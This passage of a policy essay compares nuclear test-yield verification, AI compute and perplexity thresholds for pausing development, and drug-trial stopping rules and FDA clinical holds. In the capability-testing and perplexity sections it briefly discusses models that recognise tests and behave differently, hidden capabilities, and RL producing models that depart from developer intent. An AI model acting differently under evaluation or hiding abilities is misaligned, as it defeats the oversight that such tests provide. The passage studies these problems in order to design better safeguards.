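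The joint experiment of 1988 broke this circle. On 17 August, Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada, and on 14 September, American scientists measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk. The Americans used a cable in a hole close to the bomb. As the shock wave spreads through the rock, it crushes and shortens the cable, and instruments at the surface record how fast this happens. A larger bomb drives the shock wave outwards faster. The deep mantle does not affect the result, because the shock wave crosses only a few metres of rock.

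The cable and independent seismic estimates both put the Soviet explosion at roughly 115 kilotons. Applying the Nevada formula to the same tremor would have given about 365 kilotons. Each side also gave the other the yields of five earlier tests. A new protocol in 1990 let each country bring its own cables to any test the other planned above 50 kilotons, and the treaty came into force that December.

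Because both governments had accepted a limit in kilotons, their scientists could find and correct the error in the conversion. A promise to avoid "unusually large" tests would have given them nothing to calibrate. This history therefore doesn't show that the number was a mistake. But for several years the badly calibrated scale made the accusation look precise, when the United States was already inclined to believe it.

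### What a safety margin costs

The Nevada formula biased every reading of a Soviet test in the same direction. Even a well-calibrated scale has random error, which pushes some readings up and others down. If a country tests a weapon at exactly the 150-kiloton limit and errors in either direction are equally likely, the reading has an even chance of being above the limit. After ten such tests, the country would have less than one chance in a thousand of never having appeared to cheat.

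The other side can avoid most false alarms by accusing only when a reading exceeds the limit by some margin, but then it misses more breaches. Seismologists in the 1980s often gave the uncertainty as a factor of two, meaning that 95 per cent of readings would fall between half the true yield and double it. The Office of Technology Assessment thought calibration could reduce the factor to about 1.3. The table shows the consequences, assuming that errors in the logarithm of the yield follow a bell curve.

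| Uncertainty | Accuse if the reading exceeds | Chance of accusing a legal 150-kiloton test | Chance of catching a 300-kiloton test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2 | 150 kilotons | 50% | 97.5% |
| Factor of 2 | 200 kilotons | 21% | 87% |
| Factor of 2 | 300 kilotons | 2.5% | 50% |
| Factor of 1.3 | 195 kilotons | 2.5% | over 99% |

With the poorer measurements, an observer who wants few false alarms has to let half of all 300-kiloton tests pass. Better measurement reduces both false alarms and missed violations, so the cables and the exchange of past yields helped more than arguing about how much margin to allow.

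Even a small error rate adds up over many tests. If each legal test at the limit had a 2.5 per cent chance of leading to a false accusation, a country that carried out twenty would have a 40 per cent chance of facing at least one. The chance of a false positive in a drug trial also grows when experts look at the results repeatedly, and they use stopping boundaries to control it.

The testing country can provide the margin instead, by staying well below the limit. To keep the risk of a reading above the limit at 2.5 per cent, it could test no more than 75 kilotons, half its allowance, under the poorer measurements, or about 115 under the better ones. Few weapons laboratories would accept the lower figure. The two governments tried a third approach in the 1970s, when they agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as a violation. That was sensible, since designers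 can't predict a yield exactly either. It did little to prevent the dispute, though, because a test that seems three times too large doesn't look like a slight breach.

### Counting computation

AI law already contains thresholds. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic that computers perform. California's SB 53 applies to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

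Training compute is fairly easy to count. Training a language model takes roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or fragment of a word) it processes. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text therefore needs about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just over the European threshold. An outsider who knows only the hardware can also make a useful estimate. If each of 20,000 chips performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the cluster will take about 145 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, far longer than a small experiment would run.

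Developers also know roughly how much computation they will use before they begin, so a halt can start before a dangerous model exists. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) proposed a compute threshold as the trigger for a worldwide pause partly for this reason. They also argued that tests for dangerous capabilities can't catch failures nobody thought to test for.

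A fixed limit on computation becomes a less reliable guide to danger as better methods let developers reach the same performance with less computation. In a 2024 analysis, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computation needed for a given level of language modelling had halved about every eight months. At that rate, two years after a law set a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, a company could stay under it and build a model that would have required eight times the limit when the law was passed.

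Some frontier AI models already seem to fall below a training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. These included models that had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. California's law also counts compute used for fine-tuning and other later changes to a model, which McCandlish's figure may not. But if the two counts are close, a company could keep a pledge to stay under 10²⁶ FLOP while releasing some of the world's most capable models.

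Developers also now use computation in ways that a training count misses. They can improve a finished model's performance by letting it work through more intermediate steps before it answers, which adds nothing to its training total. They can also train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. A rule can include the larger model's computation in the small model's total, but someone has to decide how much of it to include, which makes the count less simple.

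Al Ramiah and colleagues expected a fixed threshold to become outdated as training grew more efficient, so they want a panel of experts to lower it whenever a model matches earlier performance with less computation. They also want regulators to be able to act quickly, as the European Commission already can without full parliamentary approval. This would help, but the experts would need capability tests to decide when to lower the threshold. The threshold would still be a number of operations, and how well it tracked danger would depend on those tests. Al Ramiah and colleagues concede that a substantial safety margin would be necessary until the tests improve, and such a margin would stop some harmless training runs.

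### Testing what a model can do

A capability test measures the danger more directly. A company might pledge to halt if its model can break into a well-defended network, and testers can give the model that task. But the score depends on more than the model.

Every score has some random error. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into one index and publishes a range with each score. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with a range from 151.5 to 158.4. If a pledge set its threshold at 155, nobody could say with confidence whether this model had crossed it. The same problem arises with a 150-kiloton bomb. Publishing the range is the right response, because an observer can then choose a margin knowing how uncertain the score is.

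Test scores also depend on the testers' effort, because models do better with well-chosen prompts, software tools and a supporting program that lets them work in steps. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, published in February 2025, made separate forecasts for low and high effort. It predicted that at the start of 2026 simple agents would solve 54 per cent of the problems in a standard software-engineering test, and the best agents 87 per cent. On those figures, a company could stay under a threshold of 70 per cent by testing its model only with a simple agent.

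A capability test is therefore much better at showing that a model has crossed a threshold than at showing that it hasn't, because a model may fail a task that it could do with the right tools. Seismologists had a milder version of this problem, since a country could weaken the signal from a nuclear test by conducting it in soft, dry rock. Unlike bombs, AI models can increasingly recognise tests, and a model that behaves differently when it detects one may get a low score for reasons unrelated to its ability.

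Tests also become less useful as models improve. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. OpenAI's GPT-3 answered 44 per cent correctly in 2020, and GPT-4 answered 86 per cent correctly in 2023. Once most new models score near the top, a much stronger model can't score much higher, and the remaining differences may reflect little more than badly written questions.

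METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to avoid a ceiling on scores by measuring the length of tasks that models can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, which it calls the model's time horizon. The scale has no upper limit, but METR can only measure time horizons within the range of its tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says the tasks behind the first estimates mostly took people eight hours or less, so METR had to find longer ones.

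In November 2026 METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon on its largely software tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase in a year. At that rate, a set of tasks with room for three doublings would last eleven months, and longer tasks are slow and expensive to prepare. If METR wanted five experts to attempt a 200-hour task, it would have to pay for 1,000 hours of skilled work to add one point to the scale.

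METR also found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimisation. Beyond that point, human performance is not much use as a benchmark. Models are also improving at tasks that are hard to score, such as open-ended research, where judges may disagree about the quality of the work. A pledge that uses a capability threshold therefore needs a plan for maintaining it. A test that could separate safe models from dangerous ones when a company made its pledge may no longer do so a year later, even if nobody has tried to cheat.

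### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

OpenAI spent much of 2026 asking for thresholds without saying what they should measure. In June, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic governance of frontier AI* observed that OpenAI's blueprint for regulation was far more specific about legal structure than about measurement methods or threshold definitions. In September, Lehane's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) called on OpenAI's behalf for shared standards on when development should slow or stop, but it proposed no scale. OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a scale on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026).

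Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A language model learns in two main stages. In pretraining it learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, and reinforcement learning comes afterwards. Perplexity belongs to the first stage. To calculate it, testers give the model a passage that it hasn't seen and record the probability, p, that it assigned to each token that actually came next. Then:

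log-perplexity = average of −ln p over all the tokens

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

If the model gives every correct token a probability of one half, the log-perplexity is 0.69 and the perplexity is 2. The model's uncertainty is then, on average, the same as in a choice between two equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1, but no model can reach that on real text because some of what people write is unpredictable.

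Pachocki published OpenAI's scores for models from GPT-3.5 to an unreleased one. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, notes that OpenAI measured them on code it had held out of training. Pachocki expected "further transformative capabilities" as models entered a log-perplexity range of about 0.68 to 0.7, though he didn't know what those capabilities would be. He therefore proposed common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would commit not to cross each limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a concrete milestone. His example was a successor to the current practice of reading the reasoning models write out as they work.

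On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, adopted a conditional moratorium with a measurable trigger as company policy. It called for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". At each threshold, developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before going further.

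The trigger has a scale, but OpenAI has not said what the first limit should be. Pachocki expects new capabilities between 0.68 and 0.7, but he didn't propose that range as the limit. OpenAI has not yet named the "other measurements". *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that OpenAI also hasn't specified what evidence would be needed to pass the monitoring check, who would review it, or who could require a pause.

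### Would perplexity work as a limit?

The most awkward technical problem, which resembles the one at Semipalatinsk, is that companies split text into tokens in different ways, and log-perplexity is an average over tokens. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000-word passage equally well, so that −ln p adds up to 900 for each. If one company splits the passage into 1,300 tokens, its model has a log-perplexity of 0.69. If the other uses 1,700 tokens, its model has a log-perplexity of 0.53 and seems to have gone far beyond OpenAI's range. Davidmanheim (2026) says in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would put its models much closer to any fixed limit.

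This is easy to correct, unlike the effect of Kazakhstan's geology. Companies can use the same passage and divide the total by the number of characters instead of tokens. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a reasonable third party could make a shared set of test passages fairly easily. They are probably right, although the passages would have to stay secret so that companies couldn't train on them. Someone would also need access to the models as they were at the end of pretraining, and companies don't release those versions.

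The size of the measurement error is less clear. OpenAI admits that it had only a small amount of held-out text. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of OpenAI's curve might be an artefact of the measurement. It also raises the possibility that OpenAI split text differently for GPT-4o than for GPT-4 without adjusting the scores. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog, doubts Ord's explanation but thinks it possible. Nobody has published an error figure for perplexity like the factor of two for bombs, so an observer can't tell a model at 0.70 from one at 0.69 with any known confidence.

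Most of the criticism concerns what perplexity leaves out. Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which published the company's pretraining curve and objected that the measure does not account for reinforcement learning. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives his figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same pretraining score, but they score 127 and 142.5 on an internal Anthropic scale of overall capability. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores only 137 on that scale, compared with 149 for o3. A limit on perplexity would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

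OpenAI's own curve suggests the same thing over a longer period. Mowshowitz observes that pretraining scores hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all the company's progress came from sources other than pretraining. A perplexity limit set just beyond GPT-4 would have allowed almost all of that progress.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to estimate the size of this gap using models that anyone can download. Among reasoning models with the same perplexity, scores on Epoch's index rose 52 per cent as fast as those of the best such models overall (likely range 35 to 75 per cent). If closed models follow the same pattern, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov reasonably doubts that the figure transfers. Companies that couldn't improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else,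 so the real effect would probably be smaller.

Even within pretraining, lower perplexity doesn't always mean a more accurate model, as *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves. For example, two models might answer ten questions that each have two possible answers. The first gives the correct answer a probability of 0.6 every time, so it gets all ten right. The second gives the correct answer 0.99 on nine questions and 0.2 on the tenth, which it gets wrong. The second model still has the lower perplexity, 1.19 against 1.67. This matters less for a limit than for choosing between two similar models, because falling perplexity has long gone with rising ability. But a small difference in perplexity can't establish which of two models is more dangerous.

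The measure is also easy to game. Larsen and colleagues point out that a company could build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. The model would give any word containing a Z a probability of zero, and since −ln 0 is infinite, its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite. This trick would be obvious, but there are probably subtler ones. Kaplan says that a company could easily make its score worse without making the model any weaker. Larsen and colleagues propose that auditors read the training code and data, and give a suspicious model a little extra training to bring out any ability that the company had hidden.

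A limit can also change what companies do even when they comply with it. Kaplan fears that a cap on pretraining would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that depart from their developers' intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. If Kaplan is right, a company could comply fully and end up with a more dangerous model. Anthropic, like OpenAI, has an interest in the choice of scale, but Kaplan's figures for GPT-4.5 and o3 concern a rival's models and would be a problem for the proposal no matter who had published them.

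Larsen and colleagues add that researchers would keep discovering better methods during a halt, even if they couldn't use them in a large training run. A company that broke its pledge could then apply them all at once. In the terms used for bomb material, the breakout time would keep getting shorter as the halt went on. They would also like to limit research on pretraining methods, but that would be much harder to check.

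They still favour the proposal, even in its present form, if a reasonable third party judges compliance. They argue that gross cheating would probably come to light and that the companies could then amend the standard. Perplexity also has a clear advantage because it reflects improvements in training methods, which a limit on computation misses. A member of METR's staff, speaking personally, made this point when OpenAI published its scores. Kaplan would keep perplexity but also track the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and the extent to which AI is speeding up AI research. To stay under all four limits dishonestly, a company would have to fool several different tests at once. But false alarms would be more common, since an error in any one test could start a halt.

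### Would a vague condition be safer?

Because companies can get round numerical thresholds, there is a case for leaving them out of a pledge. A company can train just short of 10²⁶ FLOP or deliberately worsen its model's perplexity score, but it can't arrange to fall just short of "an unacceptable risk". Vague wording also covers dangers that nobody foresaw when they wrote the pledge. Courts regularly apply vague standards, such as the rule that drivers must take reasonable care, which no list of speeds and distances could replace.

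The comparison with courts shows where the argument goes wrong for self-imposed pledges. A judge, not the driver, decides what reasonable care means, but Marlow itself decides what counts as "a serious concern". It doesn't need to flush the river before a sampling, because it can conclude that forty cells per litre is not yet serious. Vague wording moves the gaming from the measurement to the interpretation, where it is easier and leaves no trace for an auditor to find. Larsen and colleagues similarly say that a perplexity limit is less gameable than a promise to write a viable safety case.

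The argument is stronger against relying on a number alone. A company that has stayed under its limit can cite the figure as proof of safety, even if its whole staff is alarmed by what the model can do. A better pledge would stop work automatically if the model crosses the threshold, and would also let an independent reviewer stop work below it, provided the reviewer publishes the reason. The company then couldn't argue its way out of a halt after a high reading, and would gain little from producing a low one.

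Deciding to resume development takes more judgement than deciding to stop, because a score below a threshold can't show that safeguards will hold against a model nobody has built yet. A threshold can still help by setting the minimum standard that evidence must meet to be considered. OpenAI's proposed milestone, a better way of monitoring models, will need such a minimum, for example the share of deliberately planted misbehaviour that a monitor must catch at a stated false-alarm rate. Choosing both figures in advance would be uncomfortable for the company, because a failure would be public and hard to excuse.

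## Stopping rules and independent judges in drug trials

Companies that test drugs on people routinely decide in advance what result would make them stop. They also give interim results to outsiders to review. In the United States, they can't restart a trial that the regulator has halted until the regulator agrees. Drug trials are therefore a good place to look for exceptions to the sceptic's third premise, that the party itself judges whether its condition has been met. The regulator has the legal power to halt a trial, so not every halted trial is a self-imposed moratorium. But companies can usually choose whether to have an outside committee monitor the results.

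### Who can stop a trial

Large drug trials usually assign patients at random to the drug or a placebo, a dummy treatment used for comparison. Often neither the patients nor their doctors know who is taking which. The sponsor, the company or institute responsible for the trial, shouldn't know either. It may learn that 50 patients have had heart attacks, but it can't tell whether 25 of them were taking the drug, which would mean little, or 40, which would be alarming.

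A data monitoring committee can tell whether a trial has met its stopping rule, because its members see the results for each group while the trial is running. An advisory group to the US National Institutes of Health proposed such committees in 1967, arguing that people closely involved in a trial couldn't be fully objective about its early results. *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), which is still a draft, describes how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) thinks the committees should work.

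| Who | What they see during the trial | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Combined results for all patients, and reports of serious illnesses | Pause or end the trial; accept or reject the committee's advice |
| Data monitoring committee | Benefits and harms in each group | Recommend continuing, changing, suspending or stopping |
| Ethics board | Usually combined results only | Withdraw approval at the hospitals it oversees |
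| Regulator | Safety reports from the sponsor, and more on request | Order a halt |

The sponsor usually appoints and pays the members of a trial's data monitoring committee, which could compromise their independence. FDA recommends that members have no other financial tie to the sponsor or its direct competitors and no other role in the trial. It also advises against appointing people with strong views about the treatment. A written charter, ideally agreed before the first patient joins, sets out when the committee meets and what it may recommend. A separate statistician prepares the figures, and the committee discusses them in a closed session. It then usually tells the sponsor to continue the trial, without revealing any results.

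The committee can only recommend a halt and the sponsor decides, so the third premise still formally holds. But sponsors almost always accept the advice, according to *Interim Monitoring* (2023), a University of Washington lecture on trial statistics. A sponsor that refused could not easily keep the matter quiet, because it must investigate the committee's safety findings and report to the FDA any serious, unexpected harm that the drug may have caused.

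American rules require an independent data monitoring committee only for emergency research on patients who can't give consent. Other sponsors have a selfish reason to want one. A company that knew the interim results could adjust the trial in response, perhaps without meaning to, and FDA might then distrust the outcome. Because the company needs FDA's approval to sell the drug, it benefits from not seeing those results. Few developers of other technologies have a similar incentive.

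### The cost of looking repeatedly

If a drug does nothing, a single test at the usual 5 per cent level has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly finding an effect. The risk of at least one false alarm rises when a committee tests the accumulating results repeatedly. With equally spaced looks and no correction, it is 8.3 per cent after two looks, 14.2 per cent after five and 19.3 per cent after ten. After a thousand looks it reaches 53 per cent, as Lakens notes in *Sequential Analysis*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook. The risk after five looks is lower than the 22.6 per cent for five tests on entirely separate patients, because each look includes all the patients from the previous ones.

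Stopping boundaries bring the total back to 5 per cent by demanding stronger evidence at each look. Statisticians express the evidence as a Z-score, the difference between the two groups divided by the typical size of a difference due to chance. For a single test, a score beyond 1.96 in either direction meets the 5 per cent level. In 1977 Stuart Pocock proposed a higher threshold that stays the same at every look. Two years later Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed one that starts very high and falls at each later look. For five looks, their threshold at look *i* is 2.04 × √(5/*i*).

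| Look | Share of results in | O'Brien–Fleming bar | Chance of a score that extreme if the drug does nothing | Pocock bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.56 | 0.0005% | 2.41 |
| 2 | 40% | 3.23 | 0.13% | 2.41 |
| 3 | 60% | 2.63 | 0.84% | 2.41 |
| 4 | 80% | 2.28 | 2.3% | 2.41 |
| 5 | 100% | 2.04 | 4.1% | 2.41 |

A trial of the drug AZT in France and the United States shows how a committee would use the table. The researchers planned to study 636 mothers and infants to find out whether AZT stopped pregnant women with HIV from infecting their babies. When they had results for 363 births, 13 babies in the AZT group had HIV, compared with 40 in the placebo group.

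If the groups were equal in size, the infection rates were 7.2 and 22.0 per cent, a difference of 14.9 percentage points. Of all 363 babies, 53 were infected, or 14.6 per cent. If AZT had no effect, the typical chance difference between the groups would be √(0.146 × 0.854 × 2/181.5), which is 3.7 points. Dividing 14.9 by 3.7 gives a Z-score of about 4.

The trial was then 57 per cent complete, close to the third look in a plan with five. A score of 4 is far beyond both bars at the third look, so the committee would recommend stopping under either rule. At the first look, the same score would have passed Pocock's bar but not O'Brien and Fleming's. The organisers ended the comparison early, in February 1994, and offered AZT to the women on placebo.

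Most statisticians prefer the falling bar because early results are unstable and staff may still be learning the procedures. It also requires fewer patients than Pocock's constant bar. In one of the University of Washington's examples, a trial that needs 165 patients in each group with no interim looks needs 168 with four looks and a falling bar of the O'Brien–Fleming type, but 195 with Pocock's. Pocock himself recommends against his method. Lakens sees a use for it when researchers have little idea how large the effect will be, since it makes an early stop more likely if the effect is big.

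Both methods assume that the committee knows when it will look at the results. In 1983 Gordon Lan and David DeMets removed that restriction by fixing in advance how quickly a trial uses up its 5 per cent allowance for false alarms. The committee can then move a meeting or add one, as long as the results didn't prompt the change.

Trials that stop early also tend to overestimate the benefit, which no stopping boundary fully corrects, because a committee is most likely to stop a trial when chance has inflated the interim result. The reading that triggers a moratorium will often overstate the danger for the same reason, so a lower reading the following month would not prove that the halt was a mistake.

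### Why stopping for harm takes judgement

Committees generally demand less proof to stop a trial for harm than for benefit, because waiting for stronger proof of harm would put the patients already in the trial at further risk. They demand more proof of benefit because, if they stop too soon, doctors may prescribe a useless drug for years.

A committee also knows in advance which benefit to measure, but a drug can do harm in ways nobody expected. If the committee compares 40 kinds of side effect at the 5 per cent level, it should expect two false alarms even from a harmless drug. If it sets a much stricter bar for each, it may miss a real danger that affects few people. Doctors may be able to identify the cause of some harms from a single patient, and FDA gives the example of agranulocytosis, a collapse in the number of certain white blood cells. But they can learn almost nothing from a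 heart attack in a trial of older people until they compare the groups. The committee then has to weigh the harm against any benefit, and there is no formula for how much nausea a patient should accept for an extra month of life.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, described in the University of Washington lecture, shows how good judges can get this wrong. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats were associated with sudden death. Many doctors were so sure the drugs helped that they thought giving anyone a placebo was unethical.

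The monitoring board chose to see the groups only as X and Y. By September 1988, 3 of the 576 patients in group X had died suddenly or had a cardiac arrest, against 19 of the 571 in group Y. The board had just approved a monitoring plan, but no boundary was in force yet. It decided to let the trial continue whichever group was taking the drugs, and did not ask which one was. The score was 3.43, above the 3.22 that would have been the plan's boundary for harm.

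By April 1989 there were 48 deaths and cardiac arrests, 35 of them in group Y. The score of 3.22 now exceeded the threshold of 2.97. The board asked which group was which and was shocked to learn that group Y was taking the drugs. It ruled out mislabelled pills and faulty randomisation, then stopped two of the three drugs. The third, moricizine, seemed harmless, so a second trial continued with it. That trial ended in 1991 because 15 patients had died or had a cardiac arrest in their first two weeks on the drug, compared with 3 on placebo.

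The board was independent of the drugs' makers, but it shared the medical profession's belief that the drugs worked. Between the two meetings, another 16 patients in the drug group died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 10 on placebo, so the delay probably caused a few deaths. If a stopping boundary had been in force in September, the board would have had to explain why it was continuing the trial. According to the lecture, boards should know which group is receiving the drug, since members who don't know will rely on what they already believe.

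### Six volunteers in Rennes

Early trials on healthy volunteers enroll too few people for statistics to help much. In January 2016 the French contractor Biotrial was testing BIA 10-2474, a drug from the Portuguese company Bial, in Rennes. Earlier groups had taken lower repeated doses without serious trouble. On 6 January a new group of eight began, six taking 50 milligrams a day and two a placebo.

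One man fell ill on the evening of 10 January, after his fifth dose, and went to hospital. Biotrial gave the other five men on the drug their sixth dose the next morning, then stopped the trial later that day as the first man's condition worsened. He died on 17 January. Four of the others developed neurological symptoms.

French government inspectors criticised Biotrial for not finding out how the first man to fall ill was before giving the sixth dose, for not telling the other volunteers, and for not informing the authorities until 14 January. Biotrial disputed the criticism. Nobody can be sure that skipping the sixth dose would have protected the other men. But six of the eight men were taking the drug, so even before anyone knew the sick man's symptoms, there was a three in four chance that he was one of them, and waiting a day would have had almost no downside.

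The people running the trial had to decide overnight whether the illness was a reason to stop, and they had a schedule to keep. Under European guidance from 2017, sponsors should write stopping rules into the plan for such trials, and a single serious reaction that the drug may have caused should be enough to halt dosing. Someone still has to decide whether the drug may have caused the reaction. A stricter rule would halt dosing after any serious illness and give investigators time to determine the cause.

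### One vaccine, several regulators

AstraZeneca and the University of Oxford promptly paused the trials of their Covid-19 vaccine worldwide on 6 September 2020, after a British volunteer developed a neurological illness. Independent experts reviewed the case, and each country's regulator then decided whether its trials could resume. Vaccinations resumed in Britain on 12 September, in Brazil on 14 September and in Japan on 2 October. The FDA did not let the American trial restart until 23 October, 47 days after the pause began.

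The regulators were judging the same vaccine and the same sick volunteer, yet Britain allowed testing to resume almost six weeks before the United States did. The FDA had to wait for safety data it had requested from trials in other countries, while the British regulator had better information about the volunteer, who was a patient in Britain. Both decisions were defensible. But independent judges can disagree, and a developer working in several countries can continue wherever the judge is quickest. The important point for the third premise is that the company could not overrule the slowest one.

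The public learned of the pause on 8 September from the medical news site STAT. Until then, it had not heard that the trials had also paused in July because another volunteer fell ill. The investigators judged that illness to be unrelated multiple sclerosis.

The trials were also too small to reveal the vaccine's most serious side effect. British regulators later put the rate of a dangerous clotting disorder at about 15 cases per million first doses. In a trial that vaccinated 20,000 people, the chance of even one case would have been roughly one in four.

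### The American clinical hold

A company needs clearance from the FDA before it gives an unapproved drug to people. The FDA can delay a trial, or suspend one that has begun, by ordering a clinical hold. *IND Application Procedures*, published by the FDA, lists the grounds for a hold. For a first-stage trial, they include an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury, unqualified investigators, a misleading brochure for the doctors involved, and too little information to judge the risk. For later trials, the FDA can also order a hold if the design clearly can't answer the trial's question.

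Under a full hold, the sponsor may not enrol anyone new, and patients already in the trial are expected to come off the drug unless FDA decides that stopping would be worse for them. A partial hold is less restrictive. CancerNetwork's *FDA Issues Partial Clinical Hold on Lorigerlimab Trial in Gynecologic Cancers* reports that the developer, MacroGenics, paused enrolment and told FDA after four patients had serious safety events and one died. FDA then made the pause mandatory, but women already in the trial could continue treatment.

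Before imposing a clinical hold, FDA normally tries to settle the problem with the sponsor, unless patients are in immediate and serious danger. It can impose the hold by telephone, but it must send written reasons within 30 days. The sponsor must then answer every point. Under a 1997 law, FDA must reply in writing within 30 days of receiving a complete response.

The 30-day limit applies only to FDA's review of a sponsor's complete answer, so a hold as a whole has no deadline. Even if FDA replies late, the sponsor must wait for its permission to resume. A new trial, by contrast, can begin if FDA raises no objection within 30 days of the application. Requiring explicit permission to restart is sensible when something has already gone wrong.

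Intellia Therapeutics, an American gene-editing company, went through the whole process in 2025 and 2026. It was testing nex-z, a one-time treatment for a disease in which a misfolded protein builds up in the heart or nerves. Two late-stage trials had enrolled nearly 700 patients, about 450 of whom had received the drug. One patient, treated on 30 September 2025, developed severe signs of liver damage. AABB's *FDA Places Clinical Hold on Intellia’s Gene Therapy Trials Following Patient Hospitalization* (2025) reports that the liver damage met the pausing criteria in the company's own trial plan. BioWorld reported the pause on 27 October, and the FDA imposed a clinical hold two days later. The patient later died.

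The FDA lifted its hold on the smaller trial, in patients with nerve disease, on 27 January 2026, after 90 days, and its hold on the heart trial on 2 March, after 124 days (Intellia Therapeutics, 2026). To resume the heart trial, the company agreed to monitor patients' livers more closely, give doctors guidance on short courses of steroids, and exclude patients with certain liver problems, recently unstable hearts or very weak hearts.

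The company had written its own trigger for pausing and obeyed it, but it needed the FDA's permission to resume. Outsiders could check the dates and the new safety measures, but they had much less evidence about the cause of death. Clinical Trials Arena's *FDA releases hold on second of Intellia’s ATTR-CM gene therapy trials* reported that the chief executive attributed the death to an infection unrelated to the liver damage, whereas Fierce Biotech's *FDA fully releases clinical hold on Intellia CRISPR gene therapy trials* reported that the liver toxicity led to the death. Intellia had a large financial stake in the answer. Its shares rose 22 per cent in early trading on the day the FDA released the first trial.

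### How common holds are, and how many become public

The FDA imposed 747 clinical holds in 2022, whereas over the previous five years its annual average had been 664. Holds on drugs reached a 12-year high while those on gene and cell therapies fell, according to Pink Sheet's *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline*. Many holds stop a trial before anyone has taken the drug. The FDA reviewed 956 cancer products whose makers had applied between 2014 and 2017 and found that it had put 75 on hold, two thirds of them before the first trial began.

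Gene therapy trials are put on hold more often. Applied Clinical Trials' *Evolving tools and perspectives for the development of cell and gene therapies* cites a review that found 30 holds across 255 trials using one kind of virus to carry genes into the body. Most holds end with the trial resuming. Companies announced 33 holds on cell and gene therapies between 2020 and 2022, and FDA had lifted about 80 per cent of them by the time researchers checked, after 6.2 months on average. That average leaves out the holds still in force, so the typical wait is probably longer.

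These figures on duration cover only holds that companies chose to announce. FDA generally can't reveal a hold on a trial that the sponsor has not made public, so news of holds comes from sponsors. Clinical Leader (2024) found at least 136 cell and gene therapy trials with publicly disclosed holds since January 2020. FDA records, which journalists obtained through a freedom of information request, show 70 such holds in 2022, the lowest number in recent years. That implies at least 210 from 2020 to 2022. Even if all 136 disclosed cases fell in those three years, about a third of the holds never became public. The comparison is rough because one source counts trials and the other counts holds, but it strongly suggests that sponsors did not disclose every hold.

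Companies can also reveal a halt before they reveal the reason. In late summer 2026, Bristol Myers Squibb said it had paused certain trials of an experimental cell therapy. It did not disclose until October, shortly before a medical conference, that a patient with multiple sclerosis had died of septic pneumonia in one of its trials of the therapy, as McKenzie (2026) reports in *BMS reveals death from septic pneumonia of multiple sclerosis patient*.

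There is better evidence on how companies describe rejected drugs, because FDA can compare their announcements with its own letters. FDA says companies omit its calls for a new safety or effectiveness trial about 40 per cent of the time. In July 2025 it began publishing the rejection letters. It paused in April 2026 after a company challenged the practice, then released 14 more letters, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters*. Companies may report holds no better than rejections, and there is no equivalent set of published letters for holds.

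Outsiders cannot infer that a trial was dangerous just because it stopped. *Genetic factors associated with reasons for clinical trial stoppage* used a language model to sort the reasons that sponsors gave for 28,561 stopped trials in a public registry. Safety or side effects accounted for 3.4 per cent and a shortage of participants for 36.7 per cent. Some sponsors may have given a less embarrassing reason than the real one, but the gap is too wide for this alone to explain it.

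### What other technologies can borrow

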